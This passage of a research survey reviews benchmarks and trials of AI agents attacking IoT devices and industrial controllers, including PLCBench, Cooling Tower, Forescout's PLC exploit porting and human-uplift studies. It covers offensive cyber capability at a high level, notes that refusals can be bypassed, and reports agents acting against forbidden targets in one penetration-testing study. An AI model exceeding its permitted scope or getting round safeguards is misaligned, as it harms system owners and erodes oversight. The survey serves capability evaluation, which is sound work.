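Academic researchers have built agents specifically for connected devices, often called the Internet of Things (IoT). *ALIoTh* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for authorised security tests of smart homes and industrial networks. One agent looks up public information about the devices, another plans the test, and several specialist agents carry out the plan and record their results on a shared board.

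The planner picks the action with the highest value of

P × I − λ × R

where P is the estimated chance that the action succeeds, I is the severity of its effect, R is the risk of disrupting something, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the system cares about that risk. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of success, an impact of 8 and a risk of 6, and another has a 40% chance, an impact of 5 and a risk of 1. With λ at 0 the values are 4 and 2, so the planner picks the riskier action. With λ at 1 they are −2 and 1, so it picks the safer one. An evaluator who raises λ to protect the equipment will therefore measure a more timid agent, and perhaps a less capable one.

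The planned test network has three devices with known flaws: a camera, a smart plug and a gateway that passes messages between devices. ALIoTh has tools for Zigbee, Bluetooth and firmware files, but the tests don't require the radio tools because all the flaws are in services on an ordinary network that the attacker has already joined. Pironti and colleagues point out that a manufacturer's cloud servers can offer an indirect way into a device, but their network includes no such servers and no phone apps.

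ALIoTh also starts with an inventory of every device's make, model and software version, which a real intruder would have to work out. A person can step in when the planner's confidence is low, and must step in for high-impact actions such as changing firmware. The experiments were still under way when the paper appeared, so it contains no success rates. The paper shows only that researchers think such a system is feasible.

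Pironti and colleagues knew of no other language-model system designed for this purpose, but *VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) had appeared in July. It pairs an agent that looks for flaws with another that attacks them, and it succeeded in 95% of 260 runs across ten scenarios based on a standard list of IoT weaknesses.

That figure is much higher than GPT-6 Astra's 38% on FrontierCyber, mainly because the targets are different. VEXAIoT's targets were IoTGoat and Metasploitable, two practice systems that their makers deliberately filled with flaws. IoTGoat imitates a router's firmware, while Metasploitable is an ordinary Linux server. Both have public walkthroughs that a model may have seen in training. The result shows that agents can reliably carry out well-known attacks on device-like software. It doesn't show how they would perform against a product that someone tried to secure,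 or cover radios, companion apps or physical connectors.

*ReproBench* (2026) comes closer to testing agents on real products. It gives an agent only the catalogue number of a publicly known flaw in a device's firmware, and the agent has to work out how to reproduce it. The 30 flaws were disclosed between 2020 and 2026. The benchmark includes only flaws with plenty of public documentation and firmware that anyone can obtain, because grading requires both. This leaves out sealed and poorly documented devices, so a high score would mainly be evidence of ability on popular devices with well-known problems.

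### Models inside conventional testing programs

Some of the largest counts of device flaws come from systems in which the language model does only part of the work. *IoTBec*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, tests devices without access to their firmware or source code. It looks for signs that a device shares a flaw known from another product. When it finds a match, a language model writes test inputs to check whether the flaw is there.

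IoTBec detected 183 flaws, 53 of them new, in devices from five large manufacturers. Its precision was 100% and its recall 93%, and it found more than seven times as many flaws as the best earlier method of the same kind. The model-written inputs led to 25 previously unknown flaws. Those 25 are a better guide to the model's contribution than the total, much of which depends on recognising flaws from other products, although the surrounding program still chose the targets.

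*PANGOLIN*, from the 2026 USENIX Security conference, uses language models earlier in the process. The models read a device's firmware, identify its web interfaces and work out what input each one accepts. A fuzzing program then tests those interfaces and uses the device's responses to correct the models' mistakes. PANGOLIN found 68 previously unknown flaws, about three times as many as the established tool LABRADOR, and manufacturers acknowledged all 68. Forty-five of the 68 were in hidden interfaces, where another tool, EAGLEYE, could identify only four.

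Reading should help most with finding hidden interfaces, because a program that only follows links between pages will never reach them. The result is good evidence that language models add something to device testing that older tools lack. But neither system shows what an agent would do if left alone with the device, and the flaws both systems report are mostly in web and network services.

| System | Target | What the model does | Result |
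|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Real phones and routers, plus software, databases and networks | Plans and carries out the whole attack | 86 of 226 challenges for GPT-6 Astra, with no figure for devices |
| ALIoTh | A camera, a smart plug and a message gateway | Plans and carries out the attack, with human approval for high-impact steps | No results yet |
| VEXAIoT | Two deliberately vulnerable practice systems | Finds and attacks known weaknesses | 95% of 260 runs |
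| IoTBec | Devices from five manufacturers | Writes test inputs | 183 flaws, 53 of them new |
| PANGOLIN | Web services in device firmware | Works out the interfaces and their inputs | 68 new flaws |

None of these results, except possibly FrontierCyber's total, measures an attack through a radio link, a connector on a circuit board, a companion app or a manufacturer's servers.

### When the agent needs hands

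Real hardware, unlike practice systems, needs somebody to handle it. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that looked for flaws in small, real firmware for embedded systems. The agents read source code, proposed possible flaws and tried to trace them in the compiled firmware. To check their ideas, they asked the researchers to run commands, install tools and, in one case, buy devices. The agents also needed a person to operate Bluetooth devices by hand so that they could install monitoring software on one of them.

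The agents also relied on human judgement. They could not identify flaws correctly unless the researchers insisted on validation, though an agent did revise a finding when the evidence didn't support it. They were also less effective without specialised tools for reading compiled programs, because the raw material was more text than they could consider at once. The team has withheld the product names and details of the flaws while manufacturers work on repairs, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the findings are.

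Under a strict test of autonomy, the first request for a purchase would have counted as a failure, although a person who knew almost nothing about Bluetooth could have run the same errands with clear instructions. It is harder to say how much the researchers' expertise contributed, because they also decided when a finding needed more proof.

Evaluators could reduce the physical help agents need by wiring up the device beforehand. In *Agent Smith Gets Hardware*, Plogas announced a conference demonstration for July 2026 in which agents would attack one cheap device through its internal hardware interface, its firmware and its traffic to the cloud. The setup used a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, with open-source tools. The planned demonstration covers more of the attack surface than any of the academic tests. Plogas promised "zero human intervention", but someone still had to choose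 a suitable device and set up the equipment. The announcement doesn't include a success rate or the number of attempts.

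## Industrial controllers

An attack on a programmable logic controller (PLC) does its damage in the pump, valve or heater that the PLC operates, whereas an attack on a phone has usually succeeded once the attacker has the data. The PLC can accept a hostile command that has little effect on this equipment. A test of industrial attacks therefore has to measure both whether an agent can reach the controller and what the equipment does afterwards.

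### The control loop

A PLC repeats a short cycle called a scan. It reads its sensors, runs its program on the readings and the operators' settings, and sends new commands to the pumps, valves and motors. The physical process responds, and the next scan starts from the new sensor readings.

Suppose a PLC keeps a water tank half full and completes 20 scans a second. Someone on the network writes "on" to the pump command, and the PLC accepts it. On the next scan, the program detects that the tank is full enough and writes "off". The network log shows a successful write, but the pump has run for only a twentieth of a second. If the pump needs 20 minutes to fill the tank, that adds about 1/24,000 of the tank's volume.

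Writes to a PLC's memory can also fail to cause lasting harm. Some values in that memory play no part in the control loop, such as a counter that only feeds a display. Even a write to the right value may shift the process only briefly before the program corrects it. Protective rules may then shut off a heater or open a drain. To cause lasting harm, an attacker has to know which values matter and how the process will respond, and people don't learn this by breaking into servers.

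### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests industrial attacks with Cooling Tower, a cyber range that contains both ordinary IT systems and operational technology. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, although it had just completed The Last Ones, AISI's company network range. The model got stuck on Cooling Tower's IT sections, so AISI warned that the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

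In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model had solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. The institute pointed out that large jumps in capability can happen without a new release, so a published failure can go out of date within weeks. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

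Cooling Tower is a chain, so its arithmetic resembles that of the radio tests:

C = I × O

To complete the range, a model must get through the IT sections and then complete the industrial part. If it almost never gets through the IT sections, as seems to have been the case in April, its completion rate will be close to zero however good it is at the industrial part. The 30% completion rate in May could mean that the model reached the industrial part in only 30% of attempts and always completed it, or that it always reached it and then failed 70% of the time. Starting some runs at the industrial part would distinguish these cases.

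There appears to be no published Cooling Tower result for a later model. The institute's December results are for Zero Energy, where the goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in a simulated company's research division (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The two OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy would probably get through Cooling Tower's IT sections more reliably than Mythos Preview did, but how they would do after that is unknown.

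### Contests and written plans

Some industrial tests involve no running process. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that competed against more than 1,000 teams in a 48-hour contest run by the industrial security company Dragos. The agent used alias1, the model that had performed poorly on CAIBench's robot tasks, and reached the top ten. The contest tested malware analysis, network forensics and reverse engineering, which are useful for investigating an attack on a plant but don't require operating its equipment.

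In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a test in which its researchers gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps towards a specified objective. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models built a complete plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered frontier models did so in between 17.9% and 31.9% of attempts, and the strongest foreign open-weight model did so in 36.2%.

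With 2,520 planning attempts in total, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But it is odd for an open-weight model to beat three frontier models. Refusals might explain some of it, but outsiders can't check because Frenos didn't name the models. Frenos also said it used a fairly simple scaffold and that a better one could have raised the scores.

A plan can look complete and still fail because the control program undoes the crucial step a moment later. A grader reading the plan won't notice this without a good model of the process.

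### PLCBench

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) tests autonomous language-model agents on four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers, connected to simulated industrial processes. Each PLC runs its real program on its real hardware, but a computer model of the plant supplies its sensor readings and responds to its commands. This is called hardware-in-the-loop testing, and the team says *PLCBench* is the first such framework to test these agents on real PLCs.

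The agent starts with network access to the PLC, its address, a description of the process and a harmful goal. It isn't told how the PLC communicates or which stored values control the process. It has up to 100 actions and one hour.

Before testing any agent, the team checked all 16 pairings of PLC and process. They left each one running untouched for an hour to check that it didn't drift into the harmful state by itself, then ran a script written with full knowledge of the set-up to show that the goal was reachable. An agent's failure is therefore easier to interpret than one on FrontierCyber, where some challenges may have no solution.

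Five models attempted each pairing three times, for a total of 240 runs. A program scored each run in six stages that the agents couldn't see. It used a log of the agent's actions, a recording of the network traffic, a map of the values that matter to the process and a trace of the simulated plant, but not the agent's own statements.

| Stage | What it requires | Runs reaching it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
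|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | Finding the PLC's service | 191 | 49 |
| Read | Getting valid data from the PLC | 142 | 49 |
| Write | The PLC accepts a changed value | 141 | 1 |
| Manipulate | The changed value belongs to the control loop | 137 | 4 |
| Disrupt | The process stays in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Impact | The full harmful goal holds for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

Of the 240 runs, 75 (31.3%) succeeded. If an accepted write had counted as success, the rate would have been 59%.

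Failures were concentrated at the start and end of the chain. In 98 runs, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the PLC. In another 62, it changed a value in the control loop but didn't achieve the goal. The process never stayed in the warning state for five seconds in 22 of these runs, and in the other 40 the agent disturbed the process but couldn't hold it in the harmful state. Of the 137 runs that reached the control loop, 54.7% succeeded.

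Only five runs failed between those two groups. Once an agent could read from a PLC, it nearly always went on to change a value that mattered. This is partly because the team deliberately left the laboratory's controllers writable. The score also depends only on which value the agent changed, so some agents may have found the right one without understanding it.

### Talking to the controller

Two of the four PLCs accounted for 96 of the 98 early failures. Agents got valid data from the other two in 118 of 120 runs. On the first difficult PLC, agents found the service every time but could read from it in only 12 of 60 runs. On the second, they found the service in only 12 runs and could read from it each time.

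So real hardware wasn't an obstacle in itself. An unfamiliar communication method was more likely the obstacle, but each method appeared on only one PLC, so the team couldn't separate its effect from that of the controller's other features. A cyber range that uses only one common industrial protocol would miss this difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues made nearly that comparison by replacing the PLCs with a software controller that used one common protocol for every process. All 60 runs reached the control loop and 30 (50.0%) succeeded, compared with a 31.3% success rate on the physical PLCs.

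Once an agent had reached the control loop, the two conditions were about equally hard. The success rate from that point was 50.0% with the software controller and 54.7% with real PLCs, and most of the difference comes from the mix of models. GPT-5.5 accounted for 29% of the runs that reached the control loop on real PLCs, but 20% of those with the software controller. Weighting GPT-5.5 at 20% in both conditions lowers the success rate on real PLCs to 49.5%. The plant was simulated in both conditions, so this comparison does not test how well the simulation matches a real plant.

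### One model far ahead

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79%). Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Claude Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. Together the other four models succeeded in 19% of their runs.

The overall success rate of 31.3% is a poor summary of the risk because an attacker can choose the best model available. Eight of GPT-5.5's ten failures occurred before it had read anything from one of the two difficult PLCs. When it reached the control loop, it succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, while the other models succeeded in 37 of 97. DeepSeek V4 Pro disturbed the process in 20 of the 23 runs in which it reached the control loop, but achieved the full goal in only five.

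GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on all 16 pairings, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only nine. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 Astra models, which may do better.

The low scores need careful interpretation because the team counted explicit refusals as failures. That is a reasonable way to measure how an ordinary version of the model responds to a harmful task, but in a dangerous capability evaluation it confuses willingness with ability. Someone who gets around the refusals will have a more capable agent than the score suggests.

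### Why some processes resist

The four processes were a single tank, a heater, a vessel in which level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four linked tanks. Once an agent reached the control loop, its success depended heavily on the process.

| Process | Runs reaching the control loop | Runs disturbing the process | Runs achieving the goal | Success after reaching the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
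| Single tank | 34 | 31 | 25 | 74% |
| Heater, and vessel with level and temperature | 70 | 65 | 39 | 56% |
| Four linked tanks | 33 | 19 | 11 | 33% |

With the four tanks, the agent had to drive one level high while keeping another in a middle range, and a change to either could upset the other. Many runs never produced a lasting disturbance. In the heated processes, agents usually disturbed the plant but struggled to keep it in the harmful state while the protective rules counteracted them. These difficulties all arose after the agent had successfully written to the right part of the controller, which might have counted as a complete attack in a conventional security test.

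The team repeated 90 runs on the two easier PLCs and the three harder processes, giving the agents more information about the plant, including intermediate measurements, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent behaviour. With this information, success after reaching the control loop rose from 38 of 86 runs (44.2%) to 57 of 89 (64.0%), but the agents were no better at finding or reading from the PLC.

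That is a large gain from a choice that evaluators might make for convenience. An intruder who could see the operators' screens might have much the same advantage, so an evaluation that limits what the agent can see could understate the danger. The starting rate of 44.2% is lower than the study's overall rate of 54.7% partly because these runs left out the single tank, the easiest process.

### What PLCBench assumes

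PLCBench starts the agent with a route to the PLC, whereas in Cooling Tower the agent has to gain that access itself. A real intruder would usually have to cross an office network first. Multiplying GPT-5.5's 79% on PLCBench by a success rate from a simulated company network would not reliably estimate its chance of completing the whole attack, because the networks between an office and a plant differ from both test environments.

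The harm is also simulated. Thirty seconds in a dangerous state doesn't establish that a real tank would overflow or a heater would fail, and no operator was watching who might have intervened. The team also wrote the control programs, which had gaps in their protection. For example, a rule might act only when one reading became extreme and miss a harmful combination of milder readings. A plant with a separate safety system that the agent couldn't write to would be a harder target. The evaluation could also understate the risk, because its rules barred agents from using the controller's management functions, which a real attacker might try.

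These restrictions make sense because tests can damage equipment. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Forescout that left the controller unusable. Researchers who want 240 comparable runs can't afford to lose many controllers, let alone a boiler.

### A robot arm in a laboratory

The consultancy Booz Allen tested frontier models on physical machinery in an isolated industrial laboratory. The models met all eight attack goals and moved a robot arm within minutes, according to Pogorelec's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). They started from a foothold at the edge of the network and reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, according to Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026).

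This test covers more of the attack than PLCBench does, from the network's edge to the movement of a physical machine. That makes it hard to argue that agents can affect industrial equipment only in simulation. But eight out of eight is the number of goals reached, not a success rate over repeated attempts, and Booz Allen designed the laboratory and sells advice on defending such systems. Moving an arm may also be easier than holding a process in a harmful state, because an arm normally goes where its controller sends it, while a well-designed tank controller keeps acting to restore the level.

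### The Energy Department's testbeds

The US Department of Energy has built two testbeds with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and only the newer one covers attacks by AI. In April, CESER (2026), the department's office for energy security and cybersecurity, announced the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which tests AI models that help run and plan the power grid. A utility uploads its model, and the testbed attacks it to check whether it will behave unsafely or leak private data. Mjölnir measures how well a model withstands attack, so a good score does not show whether that model could attack a substation. The testbed is unrelated to Mjolnir, the tool that searched for flaws in the firmware and designs of security chips.

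Stormbreaker followed in July. It extends the earlier testbed to language models and agents working in power systems and other industrial settings. According to CESER (2026), it can evaluate offensive as well as defensive uses.

Its two methods suit the problems encountered in PLCBench and Cooling Tower. In "configuration transfer", evaluators change one part of the set-up, such as the instructions, the tools or the target, and measure the difference. PLCBench did this when it compared narrow and fuller views of the plant. In "limit discovery", evaluators make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. This should help to show how far through a chain of steps the model can get, and keep the test useful as models improve.

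CESER has invited utilities, equipment suppliers and national laboratories to ask about demonstrations and joint work. Stormbreaker shows that the US government is prepared to test for industrial attack capability, but CESER's announcement gives no scores for any model.

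## Evidence that models help people attack devices

Most of the results so far come from agents working alone. The evidence about people working with models comes from controlled trials and from published cases in which someone used a model on a real device. The cases have no comparison group, and there appears to be no published trial of attacks through radio links, firmware, chips or industrial controllers, so nobody has yet measured uplift for these attacks.

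### What an uplift study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model helps beginners attack a wireless thermostat. They recruit volunteers, record each person's experience and randomly choose half of them to work with the model. Everyone gets the same thermostat, bench equipment, goal and time limit. The simplest measure of uplift is then

U = s₁ − s₀

where s₁ is the share of people with the model who reach the goal, and s₀ is the share of people without it who do.

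Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't. Recording participants' experience lets researchers check that the groups are similar and estimate the effect on beginners and specialists separately.

The group without the model should have everything else, including the internet. The 153-person biology trial that CSIS cites, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), is a good example. Beginners worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. Both groups used laptops supplied by the study, and the team blocked access to models on one group's laptops and network.

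In that trial, which had about 77 people in each group, four people with models (5.2%) completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). When a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, even a useful model may not change the completion rate much, so a good trial also needs easier steps that are scored separately. The success rates on the individual tasks didn't differ significantly either.

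Small trials can reliably detect only large effects. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. A trial of that size with the thermostat would need about 400 volunteers and enough bench equipment for all of them.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle refusals. The biology trial used models without their safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests), so it measured how much the models could help someone who got around those safeguards. A trial using the ordinary public versions would measure how much the models help people who haven't bypassed the safeguards.

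A study can also test the model working alone, to show how much of its ability people manage to use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this and found that the models alone often did better than novices using them. On written or computer-based tasks, an agent's score can therefore overstate what a beginner would achieve with it.

### Forescout's controller experiment

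The best-documented case of a model helping to attack a device involves a PLC. In September 2026 Forescout published an account of a researcher working with Claude Code to adapt a known attack. Forescout had already discovered the flaw behind it and written a working attack for one PLC. The researcher gave Claude that attack, the firmware of a similar PLC and access to that similar PLC.

Claude analysed the firmware, wrote code and tested it on the device. It crashed the second PLC, but gaining control took much longer. Claude followed false leads, and one session ended with an attack that didn't work. The researcher switched to a stronger model, pointed it to the relevant part of the firmware and helped it interpret what it found. Daniel dos Santos, who leads the research group, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how".

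The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of working time over several days and cost $535.74 in model use. That cost excludes the earlier sessions and the researcher's pay. Once the attack worked, Claude produced two harmless demonstrations of it in 12 minutes. In a later session, the researcher asked for something more ambitious, and one of Claude's attempts permanently disabled the PLC.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI and ended up with a working PLC, so the uplift for this researcher could have been negative. The experiment is also weak evidence about beginners, who couldn't have supplied the corrections. But it shows that a model can do a large part of this work on a closed device without source code. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had replaced with newer versions by September.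 A current model would probably need less guidance.

### A 3D printer and some PC accessories

*Never gonna print you up!* (Dixken, 2026) describes a week Dixken spent looking for flaws in his own Prusa 3D printer with Claude Opus 4.8 and a fuzzing program. Dixken is a freelance engineer who works on server infrastructure and databases. He had competed in capture-the-flag contests for years and had found flaws in real web applications, but he was fairly new to firmware and hardware.

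He reported 14 findings to the manufacturer, Prusa, covering about 23 separate defects. The most serious let him run his own code on the printer's main controller. He confirmed three of the findings on the physical printer. The other 11 rested on software tests or reading the source code, and he sent ten of them in a separate package so that Prusa wouldn't give them the same weight as the rest. Prusa has since fixed all 14.

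The model's contribution is harder to measure. Dixken had a long list of candidates for the hardest step, only one of which worked. He could give the model most of the work of ruling out the others, then check its results. He decided where to start looking, and he reviewed the less certain findings himself before sending them. So the model seems to have saved him a lot of tedious work, while he supplied much of the direction and judgement. He also had the advantage of the firmware's source code.

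*AI Hacking Has Arrived In The 3D Printing Industry* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the flaws affected 15 Prusa models and that the company knew of no attacks outside Dixken's tests. The most serious attack required control over a service that the printer uses, or the ability to intercept its messages, so a stranger on the internet could not simply take over any Prusa printer. Stevenson also argues that expertise and time are no longer barriers, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from the case of someone with years of practice in a neighbouring field. The case better supports the narrower claim that a person with general security skills can move into firmware within a week with a model's help.

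Chaz Schlarp, a senior security engineer at Amazon, had more relevant experience. According to TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* (August 2026), he used Claude to reverse-engineer accessories from Asus, Insta360 and Elgato, including a webcam and a microphone, because he wanted better control over them. The work took hours, and Claude did most of the work of applying modified firmware. Schlarp said the result also scares him, since an attacker might want to change an accessory's firmware for other reasons.

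The model probably helps a specialist like Schlarp work faster. Measuring how much time it saved would require comparing his pace with the model to his own pace, or a similar engineer's, without it.

### What a success story leaves out

Each of these cases shows that a person working with a model has succeeded on real hardware, which refutes the idea that models are useless for this work. But the cases can't show how often such attempts fail. Suppose 200 hobbyists each spend a week trying to break into a printer with a model's help, and ten succeed and write blog posts about it. The public would see the same ten posts whether the model provided no uplift, because ten would have succeeded without it, or raised the success rate from 0.5% to 5%, because only one would have.

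People rarely publish their failed attempts, but Forescout described its unsuccessful approaches and its ruined PLC.

The cases are more useful for showing where help matters. Forescout and Dixken both spent most of their effort working out how one device behaved, and in Forescout's case the code then took minutes to produce. A trial that tested only whether people could write the final code would miss the part of the work where a model might help most.

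### Attacks on industrial controllers

Forescout published its experiment a few weeks after attacks on water utilities in 12 US states. Cybersecurity Dive attributes the attacks to suspected Iran-linked hackers. The attackers changed passwords and temporarily stopped operators from monitoring their equipment. Some utilities briefly suspended water service or had sewage floods.

The US National Security Agency also warned in August of an active threat to Siemens PLCs, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. The article's brief account of the warning doesn't describe any use of AI. The "AI-powered" attacks in the headline refer to Forescout's experiment. Evidence that attackers had used AI to write their tools would be more relevant, but it still wouldn't show whether they could have written the same tools without AI.

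The PLCs in the water attacks were reachable from the internet, and Forescout points out that the attackers didn't need a sophisticated exploit to disrupt them. This suggests that a skilled group gains little from a model when equipment is that exposed. The uplift could be larger for a group that doesn't know what a PLC is, or for a skilled group facing equipment that is harder to reach.

### The RAND trial

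Controlled trials of cyberattacks have so far used ordinary computers and networks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three attack chains. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

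Most of the differences in completion rate between participants with and without AI were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

This is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Even if all 157 people had attempted the same chain, the trial could have reliably detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 10% to 27%. Dividing people by skill makes the groups even smaller. The hard chains had the same problem as the full sequence in the biology trial.

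Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seem to have given people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. A trial that recorded only complete attacks would not have detected this uplift.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. Comparing only the people who finished can also understate how much the model helped, because weaker participants who could finish only with AI may be slow and raise that group's average time.

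Refusals also hindered the people with AI. Half of them had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

That result soon went out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and stepped in mainly when a process froze.

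This follow-up tested agents rather than people, and one model saved time by building on changes that another had left on the target. Even so, most novices who can install the program would probably now succeed. When an agent can do the whole job, a beginner can use it to do at least as much as the agent can alone. This reasoning is weaker for a device that somebody has to open, wire up or carry within radio range, because the beginner then has to do part of the job.

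### Professional testers with and without a model

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect among people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the target network. Two experts scored each confirmed finding from 1 to 8 points by severity, and a third helped settle disagreements. The researchers also ran the same agent once on its own.

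| Measure | With the model | Without the model | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Runs with a finding inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| Runs with actions against forbidden targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Total actions against forbidden targets | 505 | 8 | 73 |

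In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model scored higher and had more findings. This is strong evidence that the model helps people who already have relevant skills, although the highest score, 158, came from someone working without it.

In its single run, the agent alone scored higher than the average person using the model but didn't get into the internal network, where 65% of the people using the model found at least one weakness. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and models together made progress that neither easily makes alone. That is plausible, but one run of the agent can't establish it, because an agent that gets in 65% of the time would still fail 35% of the time.

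The actions against forbidden targets would matter more with a radio transmitter than on a copied network. Four people accounted for 87% of these actions, but even without them and their partners, 11 of the remaining 16 people with the model went outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 16 without it.

The measures count weaknesses across a whole network and don't break them down by type of device, so they give no estimate of uplift for hardware. It may also become harder to find a comparison group of people who don't already use models. In the team's separate survey of 167 people with penetration testing experience, 95% had used a language model for such work in the previous year. Taking a model away from someone who normally relies on it measures something slightly different from giving one to someone who has never had one.

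### When teams choose for themselves

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day online contest in November 2025. Hack The Box, which runs the contest and sells training for people and AI systems, calls this the largest controlled comparison of its kind. But teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so the results are hard to interpret. The teams with agents may have been more skilled to begin with, or may have tried harder.

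The size of the advantage also depends on which teams are included. Hack The Box reports that among all teams that attempted a challenge, those with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7. The second comparison leaves out 28% of the teams with AI and 54% of the human-only teams, and those human-only teams may include many people who looked at one challenge and gave up. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best team with AI solved 32.

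### Reverse engineering

The human trial closest to firmware work, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), observed 24 novices and 24 experts for more than 109 hours as they tried to understand two compiled, contest-style programs. A language model gave the experts almost no benefit, but it helped novices understand the programs about twice as fast and reach the experts' level, mainly by summarising what each function did.

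This fits Dixken's experience better than Schlarp's. A person with general skills who is new to firmware may gain a lot from an explanation of unfamiliar code, whereas a specialist can often read it unaided. But Schlarp was apparently using Claude to do the work rather than explain it, which could save even an expert time. The trial also tested only whether participants could understand programs, not whether they could change a device's behaviour or find out whether a supposed flaw was real.

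### Project Fetch

The closest trial involving work with a physical device used a robot dog and did not include an attack. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly divided eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had a day to get the robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the maker's controller, then with the team's own program, and finally without human control.

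The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed incorrect information online, gave up on the easiest method of connecting and made so little progress that the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

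This is relevant to attacks because anyone who wants to control an unfamiliar device faces the same obstacle, with or without permission. In PLCBench, too, agents often failed before they obtained any data from the controller. RadioMaster made the other trial-like comparison on hardware by timing five radio engineers, also on ordinary engineering work.

Project Fetch is a very small trial, though. The eight people worked as two teams, so there was only one comparison, and one person's lucky choice of method could have decided much of the result. All of them normally used Claude every day, which probably made the team without it slower than people used to working without it. The hint helped that team catch up, which shifted the result in the other direction.

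Claude's help also had drawbacks. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, some of it for side projects. It also took longer to write its control program, although the program was easier to use. At one point the team miscalculated how far its robot would travel, and the robot charged towards the other team's table. An organiser had to grab it and switch it off.

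In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks to do on its own. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved Claude's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Claude averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot without help.

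Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't correct the robot's movements precisely enough to bring the ball back. People using the hand controller had fetched the ball after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers wrote a program that fetched it automatically.

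## Whether software scores can stand in for radio and hardware tests

Tests on real devices are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so evaluators need a good reason to run them. There are serious arguments that the gap in coverage matters little. Software scores may already predict how well a model handles radios and hardware, hardware attacks may do little harm because they are too hard to scale, and the strongest models already have the highest risk rating.

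### Whether the skills rise together

The best argument for relying on software scores is that different abilities have improved together. Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that recent gains in cyber capability follow long-standing trends. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

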